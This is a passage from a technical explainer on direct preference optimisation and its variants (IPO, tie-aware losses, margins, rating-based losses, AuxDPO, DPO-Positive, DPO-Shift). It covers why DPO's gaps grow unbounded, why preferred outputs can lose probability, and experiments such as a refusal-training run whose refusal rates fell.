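| Share of comparisons won | Best log-ratio gap | Change in the odds |
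|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 75% | 11 | 59,000 times |
| 90% | 22 | 3.5 billion times |
| 99% | 46 | about $10^{20}$ times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Contrary labels keep the gap finite. If 75% of labels favour one response, widening the gap beyond 11 adds more loss on the other 25% than it saves on the 75%. If every label favours the same response, the loss, $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, keeps falling as the gap grows. Reducing that loss to 0.01 takes a gap of about 46, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 23.

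Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why the KL constraint weakens when one output always beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the winning output must have an infinitely higher reward. The closed-form optimum divides the reward by beta, but the difference remains infinite, so the losing output gets zero probability however large beta is. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is finite. If the reference model gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each, moving all the probability to one of them produces a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69.

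Using the kernel's score as a reward would have limited the gap. The two plates differ by 0.17 in IoU, so at a beta of 0.1 the KL-penalised objective is maximised at a gap of 1.7, which multiplies the odds by about five. Reinforcement learning on the score and DPO on the labels therefore train the model towards different policies, even with the same beta and evaluator.

A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model does not cause this on its own. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with a learned reward model share an optimum even when preferences do not follow that model, provided that the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite rewards. With deterministic labels, the loss has no such minimum.

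Human data can also break this assumption. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time but only one person compares the pair, the recorded share is 100%. RLHF is partly protected because, in practice, the reward network underfits such labels and its scores stay finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes losing this protection as a drawback of removing the reward model. Human labels also tend to conflict across similar pairs, and because all pairs share the same model weights, these conflicts limit the score gaps between answers. A consistent simulator produces far fewer conflicts.

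Real training runs stop long before any gap becomes infinite. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient has fallen to 0.01 by the time its gap reaches 46, and the CAD, graphics and alloy models described earlier were trained for only one to five passes over each set of pairs. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore do much to determine how far the model moves from the reference model, which in theory beta controls.

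### Identity preference optimisation

To restore the constraint, Azar and colleagues first write a more general objective. They take the probability that the policy's output beats a comparison output, apply an increasing function $\Psi$ to it, and maximise the average result minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. On this scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.3% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

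Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, $\Psi(p)=p$, so no output can earn more than 1. A derivation much like DPO's then leads to a loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target is $1/(2\beta)$ because each pair is counted twice, once as a win for $y_w$ with a target of $1/\beta$ and once with the outputs swapped and a target of zero. The squared error is smallest halfway between the two. At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, and a gap of that size multiplies the odds by about 150. If the gap grows beyond the target, the loss rises and training reduces the gap.

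Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a problem with no prompt and three possible outputs, A, B and C. Each pair had one label, with A preferred to B and C, and B preferred to C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform starting policy as beta increased. At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target is a gap of 5 in log probability between the outputs in each pair. The three gaps can't all be 5, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two. The least-squares compromise is 3.3 from A to B, 3.3 from B to C and 6.7 from A to C. This gives A a probability of 96%, compared with 45% at a beta of 1.

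Azar and colleagues say these minimal experiments are enough to prove that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from problems with three or four outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support at a larger scale. In its experiments on summarisation models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO under the same constraint.

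One weakness of IPO, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit, is that its optimum depends on the distribution of the comparison outputs, because an output's reward is its win rate against them. A plate with an IoU of 0.83 gets almost the maximum reward if the comparison outputs are mostly broken programs, and very little if they are mostly perfect plates.

The fixed target also does not depend on how strongly the reference model favours one output over the other. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected output by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-odds, the IPO loss can reach zero with the pair still in the wrong order. For example, if the reference model makes a long preferred program $e^{30}$ times less likely than the rejected one, IPO with a beta of 0.1 reaches zero loss when the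 preferred program is still $e^{25}$ times less likely.

### Ties, margins and ratings

IPO and DPO each give every preference pair the same target, which is finite in IPO and unlimited in DPO, so neither accounts for how much better the preferred output is. Liu and colleagues list this as a key limitation of DPO. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add that a preference label doesn't show whether the model should imitate both outputs because they are good or avoid both because they are bad.

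#### Ties

DPO requires a winner in each pair, so people who build datasets usually discard ties. With machine feedback, this can remove a lot of data, since two circuits may pass the same number of tests and a judge that scores out of 10 will often give two responses the same score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping near-ties in the preference data. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model.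 The formula for the best gap suggests this result, because a true tie has $p=0.5$ and therefore a best gap of zero.

Their remedy replaces the Bradley–Terry model with an older one that allows for ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. If $d=\beta h$ is the difference in implicit reward, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

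Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to log 3, so two equal outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded result, so a win pushes $d$ up and a tie pulls it towards zero. They also tried the Davidson model, which makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

With either model, adding the tied pairs no longer reduced quality. The policies translated about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, with a lower KL divergence from the reference model.

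In the same experiments, a model trained with DPO only on clear preferences treated many new tied pairs as near-certain wins for one side. The difference in implicit reward on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 at a beta of 0.1, compared with 1.3 when the model was trained with the Rao–Kupper loss on data that included ties. The smaller spread comes entirely from the ties, because the Rao–Kupper loss for a win is DPO's loss shifted by $\alpha$ and still has no minimum for an output that always wins.

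#### Margins

A margin makes wide wins count for more. It is a number $m$ subtracted inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

With a margin of 3, a pair starts with a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5, and its weight stays above 0.5 until its difference in implicit reward reaches 3. The margin can be the same for every pair, or it can be the difference between the two outputs' scores.

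Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared these choices on chat data scored by language models. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with each loss and used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those from plain DPO. The model trained with a fixed margin of 1 won 54.9% of comparisons, and the one trained with a margin equal to the score difference won 61.3%. The model trained with no margin, but with each pair's loss multiplied by the score difference, won 53.7%.

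Their own method had a win rate of 62.4%, which is within error of the result for the score-based margin. In their method, an annotator judges which of two preferences is stronger, and the model's current implicit reward difference on the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair. This makes sense where annotators find it hard to give consistent scores. Someone with a simulator already has scores, so the score-based margin is the more relevant result for them.

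One version of the method gave weak preferences the same representation as strong ones. It labelled 80% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 71% for plain DPO, but its answers won only 57.8% of comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy labels on narrow wins. That explanation would not apply to a deterministic evaluator, because its narrow wins are as reliable as its wide ones. However, learning from those narrow wins might still do little to improve the output.

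#### Ratings and regression

Viano and colleagues obtain a margin from first principles. They add a rating of each output to the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeat DPO's derivation, which puts the difference in ratings inside the sigmoid. They call the result rating DPO. Another of their methods adds a second term to the ordinary DPO loss. For a pair whose ratings differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

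$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\frac{(\Delta-\beta h)^2}{2V}$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings, so a small $V$ expresses confidence in them. The squared term stops the gap from growing without limit. Even for an output that always wins, the difference in implicit reward settles at less than $V/2$ above the difference in ratings.

The squared term can also be used alone, as in a method called Distilled DPO. This is regression on the reward: training fits the difference in implicit reward to the difference in score. The partition function cancels as it does in DPO, unlike in direct reward optimisation. With IoU as the score, the target gap is the difference in IoU divided by beta. At a beta of 0.1, the three losses aim for these gaps:

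| IoU of the two plates | DPO | IPO | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 and 0.82 | no limit | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 and 0.83 | no limit | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 and 0.10 | no limit | 5 | 8.5 |

Only the regression targets match the optimum of the original objective, but they make the scale of the score matter. In the alloy study, the penalty of 1,000 served only to rank the worst fault first. With regression at the same beta of 0.5, the target would be a gap of about 2,000 between an alloy with that fault and one without it. DPO ignores the scale of the score, which is an advantage when there is no good justification for the particular numbers.

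Ratings also allow stronger theoretical guarantees. The known guarantee for DPO, which Viano and colleagues restate, bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows as $R^2e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, so doubling $R$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of pairs by more than 200. The exponential arises because a far better output wins almost every comparison, so even many comparisons provide little information about how much better it is. Accurate ratings provide that information directly, which removes the exponential, and some error in them is tolerable.

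In tests on chat prompts with three starting models of seven or eight billion parameters, rating DPO had the highest average win rate and the two-term loss came second. Both beat DPO and IPO, which use only the order, and Distilled DPO, which uses only the ratings. A language model produced the ratings in the standard dataset, so order and rating may each have corrected some of the other's errors. When the scores come from a simulator, the order follows from them and adds no information, so regression alone is a more reasonable choice than these results suggest.

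### Outputs that no pair contains

All of these losses depend only on the outputs in the preference pairs. A round of CADFusion's preference training covers at most 3,000 sequences, a tiny fraction of those the model could generate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use linear algebra to show what training on so few outputs leaves undetermined.

Preference data can be written as a matrix $Q$ with a row for each preference pair and a column for each possible output. Each row has +1 under the preferred output, −1 under the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying $Q$ by the vector of log-ratios, $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives the gap $h$ for every pair, and the loss depends only on these gaps. Since $Q$ has far more columns than rows, its rank is much smaller than the number of outputs, and many different policies produce exactly the same gaps. For example, halving the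 probability of both outputs in a pair leaves their gap unchanged. The probability they lose has to go to other outputs, but the loss does not depend on which ones.

Their smallest example has three outputs and two conflicting labels. One label ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, the other ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$, and neither includes $y_3$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities, any policy that also gives them equal probabilities minimises the loss. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) does this, and so does (0, 0, 1), as the limit of policies such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). If $y_3$ is a program that crashes, the second policy always outputs a crashing program but has the same loss as the first.

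A deterministic evaluator never gives conflicting labels for one pair, but the DPO loss still allows both outputs' probabilities to move together, whatever the labels are. The conflicting labels in the example only ensure that the loss has a minimum. The toy case that Zeng and colleagues reproduce has one pair and no conflict, and its third output is just as unconstrained.

Bad solutions can exist without training finding them. If every output had its own adjustable score, training on a pair would not change the score of an output outside it, such as $y_3$. But a language model uses the same weights to score all its outputs, so training on a pair can change the others too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step, so each possible output was a path through a tree. They fine-tuned the network on the preferred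 path of a single pair, then trained it on the pair using DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three losses, training moved substantial probability to paths not in the data.

IPO's finite target therefore doesn't solve this problem. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover every output the reference model can produce, and show that it has infinitely many optima if the comparisons omit one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not how far either probability has moved from its value under the reference model.

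How much coverage is enough depends on the method. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) measures it with the largest ratio between a policy's probability of an output and the probability of that output in the data distribution $\mu$:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If a policy writes some program half the time and the data distribution produces it once in a million samples, $C$ must be at least 500,000. The paper proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need such a bound for every policy that training might reach. Online reinforcement learning needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. An online method measures the divergence on fresh samples from the policy, so the penalty rises when the policy starts to write something the reference model would not. An offline loss can't detect this change if the new output appears in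 none of the preference pairs.

The need for full coverage applies to worst-case guarantees. Gopalan and colleagues object that the proof constructs a policy far from the reference model whose implicit reward is nearly correct on the data, but doesn't show that DPO would ever reach that policy. They also show that full coverage is not sufficient. In the three-output example described earlier, a model with a single weight learns to avoid the best output even though the reference model gives each output a probability of one third, so $C$ is only 3.

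### When the model cannot represent the optimum

DPO fails in that example because the model is too rigid. Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified in such cases because it estimates a reward function from a family that doesn't contain the true one. The estimate then depends on how often each comparison occurs, so training can make the model better or worse depending on which pairs are chosen.

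The harm in their example takes a lopsided dataset. Number the outputs as before, with the second the best and the third the worst, and let $n_{13}$ be the number of comparisons between the first and third, and so on. Differentiating the average loss at the start of training shows that DPO moves the wrong way only if

$$n_{13}>2\,n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}$$

DPO correctly makes the best output more likely when the data contains equal numbers of each comparison. If the labels are deterministic instead of following the Bradley–Terry curve, the 1.65 becomes 1, so a slightly smaller imbalance causes the failure.

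If pairs are drawn at random from the reference model, DPO initially pushes on each output in proportion to its wins minus its losses. On average, this push is the policy gradient with the output's win rate as the reward. The first small step therefore improves the average win rate against the reference model if it can be improved at all, even in a model that can't represent the optimum. Later steps aren't guaranteed to improve it, because the weights change and the pairs still come from the old policy. Rules such as pairing the best sample with the worst, or the alloy study's rule of preferring only the top quarter of designs, remove the guarantee even for the first step.

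*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* distinguishes limits on the reward model from limits on the policy. When an evaluator such as a simulator provides the score, reinforcement learning can use it directly, so only limits on the policy matter. DPO has no separate reward model, so limits on the policy also limit the rewards it can learn. Ratings do not remove this difficulty, as the guarantees of Viano and colleagues also assume that the policy can represent the optimum for any bounded reward.

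Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each output in the data:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)+\delta_w-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\delta_l\big)$$

These numbers can absorb the part of the preferences that the model cannot express, so that part no longer distorts the weights. Without a restriction, they could absorb everything and the model would learn nothing. A penalty therefore keeps the average of $\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ near zero, which restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter the policy RLHF finds. The proof that this recovers the RLHF policy covers only large values of $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

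They tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model whose initial accuracy was 25.4%. In one experiment, the preference pairs came from the benchmark's own training portion and ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so the labels were as deterministic as a checker's. DPO reached 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In the other experiment, the pairs came from general chat data, and the scores were 27.1%, 31.7% and 39.3%. AuxDPO's gains are large, but they do not establish that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy. The extra variables may also compensate for wrong labels, and IPO, which does not address misspecification, achieved more than a third of AuxDPO's improvement over DPO on the chat data.

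## Why preferred outputs can become less likely

During DPO training, the preferred outputs often become less likely than they were at the start, even though the loss keeps falling. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the two outputs in a pair have changed relative to each other. Take the earlier pair in which the reference model gives the preferred program a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.05. With beta at 0.1, moving these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.04 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.662. Now suppose that training moves them to 0.003 and 0.004 instead. The log-ratio gap is the same in both cases:

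$$\log\frac{0.03}{0.02}-\log\frac{0.04}{0.05}=0.4055+0.2231=0.6286$$

$$\log\frac{0.003}{0.02}-\log\frac{0.004}{0.05}=-1.8971+2.5257=0.6286$$

The loss is therefore 0.662 either way. The two programs still have a combined probability of 0.07 after the first move, but only 0.007 after the second. The other 0.063 has gone to programs that nobody ran or scored. The loss does not depend on which programs receive that probability, as Kim and colleagues prove for any policy that minimises it.

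In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred outputs while the loss improves. They describe it as benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained for a thousand passes on 100 pairs of dialogue responses. Between the first pass and the last, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them therefore grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Few people would train for that long, but the average for the preferred responses had already dropped to −280.5 after a hundred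 passes. *ACPO* (2026) shows a delayed fall in a vision-language model trained with DPO, where the implicit reward of the preferred outputs rose briefly and then declined steadily.

### Where the lost probability goes

The two halves of the DPO gradient act on the same weights. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the preferred output's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected output. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the preferred output's log-probability in proportion to

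$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term comes from raising the preferred output's probability and the second from lowering the rejected output's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected output's probability also lowers the preferred output's, which falls overall if the second term is larger. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of the held-out chat pairs they tested. For those pairs, the second term lowers the preferred output's probability, though not necessarily by enough to outweigh the first.

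Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the last step of the network. Before each token, the model summarises the prompt and the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its dot product with the hidden vector gives the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For a pair of single-token answers, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the scores of any other tokens whose vectors point that way.

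Suppose a vocabulary has only three words, and each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how strongly the word expresses disagreement and one for how plain it is. If the preferred output is "No", with vector (1, 0.5), and the rejected output is "Never", with vector (2, 0), training moves the hidden vector by their difference, (−1, 0.5), towards less disagreement and plainer words.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
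|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0.5) | −0.75 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0) | −2.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | +1.25 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Training raised the preferred answer "No" from 17 to 59 times as likely as "Never", which improved the loss, but "Yes" gained far more probability than either. The vectors for "No" and "Never" share most of the component that expresses disagreement, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it and leaves a direction that has little to do with saying no.

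Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement and required a one-token answer. They gave each model a pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then trained it by DPO on a single prompt. They averaged the results over ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability at any point in training.

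| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred answer's probability | Notable gains among other meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |

The last row shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, but the fall is harmless because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. In general, when the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other forms of the preferred answer. The harmful shifts came from pairs with similar meanings. Earlier work attributed the fall to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, or the initial fine-tuning. Conflicts between examples can't explain these results, because training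 used a single prompt with one-token answers. The results were also similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all the tokens of the preferred output, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected output, then

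$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the earlier expression with its sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred answer's probability. It relies on a simplified theory that treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust each of them freely. To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two chat datasets, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each set. On the main dataset, the sets with higher scores always produced larger falls, and those with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the falls, so pairs that look alike to a person are not necessarily the risky ones. High scores often went to pairs whose rejected answer was longer, because a longer text adds more positive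 terms to the first product.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point to another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. Softmax makes all the probabilities at a position add up to 1, so lowering one token changes the rest. If training lowers token $l$ and each token's score can move freely, the score of token $k$ changes by

$$\eta\,(\pi_k-\mathbf{1}[k=l])$$

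where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi_k$ is the token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the token being lowered and 0 for every other. The most likely token gets the largest boost. The table shows one step of size 1, first with an unlikely token as the rejected one and then with the most likely token.

| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
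| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Lowering D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10. Most of that gain comes from B and C, even though neither was rejected. Lowering A does not take probability from B or C. So if B is part of the preferred output, training against a rejected output that the model was already unlikely to write can make B less likely too.

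In a real pair, DPO also raises the probability of the preferred output. At the first token where the two outputs differ, the preceding text is the same, so the side effects of raising one token and lowering the other cancel. After that token, the preceding texts differ, and nothing directly offsets the downward push on the rejected output. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this setting. Their account does explain why, as they and others report, preferred outputs fall more when the model was fine-tuned for longer before DPO. Longer fine-tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and squeezing is stronger in a concentrated distribution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the end state, in which probability collapses onto the model's single most likely output, and both preferred and unseen outputs become less likely.

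The two accounts lead to different advice about data. To avoid squeezing, rejected outputs should be ones the model is likely to write, which favours sampling them from the model itself. But two samples from the same model for the same prompt tend to be alike, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest avoiding pairs of similar outputs.

### Refusals that training made rarer

Razin and colleagues' largest experiment went wrong even though it used samples from the model itself. They wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

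During DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drop.

Both models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. These pairs are similar to one that prefers "No" to "Never". Training lowered the probability of the dispreferred refusal, but the preferred refusal also became less likely, and complying responses became more likely. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and training only on pairs of complying responses was just as harmful.

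They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. The filtered pairs mostly contained one refusal and one response that complied. A label on two refusals gives no information about whether to refuse, so dropping every pair with two refusals or two compliant responses might have worked nearly as well, without computing a score. In a further test, the models trained on human-labelled answers from a variety of other models. The preferred answers became more likely, and the refusal rates did not fall.

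### A CAD model that stopped producing valid designs

CADFusion, the CAD model that Wang and colleagues trained on scores for rendered pictures, is one example. Its full training alternates DPO with supervised fine-tuning, but they also trained versions without this alternation. The last column of the table below again counts failed outputs as 0.

| Training | Judge's score out of 10 | Outputs that failed to render | Score with failures counted as 0 |
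|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.69 | 4.84% | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO only | 5.94 | 88.87% | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with a likelihood term | 6.21 | 3.46% | 6.0 |
| DPO alternating with fine-tuning, five rounds | 8.96 | 6.20% | 8.4 |

With DPO alone, nearly nine in ten sequences drew nothing, and the few that rendered scored lower than before DPO.

Likelihood displacement is a likely explanation. Both sequences in every pair were valid, because a filter had removed those that failed to render. If both lost probability, that probability had to go to sequences outside the pairs, and most strings of text are not valid CAD sequences. The setup also had features that the two accounts above associate with displacement, since sequences for the same description often differ only in a few dimensions and 40 passes of fine-tuning had probably concentrated the model's distribution.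 Adding a term that directly supports the preferred sequences reduced the failures to 3.46% (third row), which also fits this explanation.

However, Wang and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of the preferred sequences, so this explanation is untested. They say only that long training on visual feedback can impair the model's ability to write well-formed sequences. Large updates could also cause this by damaging what the model had learned, without specifically lowering the probabilities of the preferred sequences. Recording the average log-probability of the preferred sequences during training would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it rose while malformed sequences became more common, displacement would not be the cause.

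The version with the likelihood term produced the fewest invalid sequences but scored well below fine-tuning alone. This may be because the term teaches the model to imitate the preferred sequences, and a preferred sequence is only the better of two samples from the model. If one sample is missing one cylinder and the other is missing two, the term raises the probability of the first, even though it is wrong. The alternating version goes back to the reference sequences instead.

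### How the remedies change the loss

Most remedies add a term to the DPO loss so that the two changes described at the start of this section no longer give the same loss. The settings in this table are only for illustration.

| Loss | Probabilities move to 0.03 and 0.04 | Probabilities move to 0.003 and 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, $\alpha=1$ | 4.169 | 6.471 |
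| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.662 | 1.231 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.75$ | 0.665 | 0.693 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.668 | 0.759 |

#### A likelihood term

The simplest addition is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The gradient now raises the preferred output's log-probability with a coefficient of $\beta$ times the pair's weight, plus $\alpha$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, this coefficient starts at 1.05, while the coefficient for lowering the rejected output's log-probability starts at 0.05. As the pair becomes well separated, the DPO part shrinks towards zero and $\alpha$ stays the same, so training approaches ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred outputs. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) examine how the loss varies with the two outputs' probabilities and find that $\alpha$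 must be chosen carefully. In their example, values of 0.01 and 0.1 leave DPO's behaviour essentially unchanged, 1 works as intended, and 10 moves the policy far from the reference model.

In the refusal experiment, a term of this kind kept refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering did. Together with CADFusion's result, this suggests that the term is better at preventing collapse than at preserving what the model was supposed to learn from the comparisons.

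#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, a method from 2024, applies a penalty only when the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

While the preferred output is above its starting probability, this is plain DPO. Once it falls below, the pull on it becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the push on the rejected output. Cho and colleagues object that the policy can still lower the loss by making the rejected output ever less likely. In the second move above, the penalty raises the loss from 0.662 to 1.231. Making the rejected program another 13,000 times less likely would bring the loss back to 0.662, with the preferred program still at 0.003. For a program of 300 tokens, that means lowering each token's probability by only about 3%.

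Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much lowering the rejected output's probability can reduce the loss. It replaces the policy's probability of that output in the denominator of the comparison with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They prove that, for a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred output's probability never drops below $1-\lambda$ times its starting value. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the probability of the preferred program in the example could not go below 0.01. The proof does not extend to many pairs that share the same weights, and this sharing causes much of the problem.

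#### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues weaken the push on the rejected output by multiplying its implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

With $f$ at 0.75, lowering the two programs' probabilities to 0.003 and 0.004 leaves the loss at its starting value of 0.693. The formula departs from DPO's derivation, because the partition function cancels only if both rewards have the same coefficient, and the method drops the remainder. The justification for the method is a calculation of the effect of one step. If the gradients of the two outputs overlap, a smaller $f$ leaves the preferred output more likely than DPO would, but usually separates the pair less well.

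DPO-Shift was tested on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with a standard chat dataset. With $f$ at 0.95, Llama's perplexity on the preferred responses in the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability was about 0.22 instead of 0.05. This confirms that the method made preferred responses more likely here, but not that the model's answers were better. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4o graded out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama and 6.88 with Qwen. Of the 16 settings of DPO-Shift, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen, and the best scores were 6.74 and 7.04. Reducing $f$ to 0.5, which weakens the push on rejected outputs, lowered the scores to 6.12 and 6.15, so that push evidently contributes something useful. Raising $f$ to 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text.

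#### Other changes to the loss

Several recent methods address the probability that moves from the pair to other outputs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the combined probability of the two outputs. In the running example, 0.03 and 0.04 would satisfy it because they add up to the original 0.07, while 0.003 and 0.004 would not. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead penalises the output that the reference model produces by always choosing its most likely token, which is roughly where the squeezing effect would move the probability. This method and DPO-Positive are both abbreviated DPOP but are unrelated. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance.

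#### Filtering and alternation

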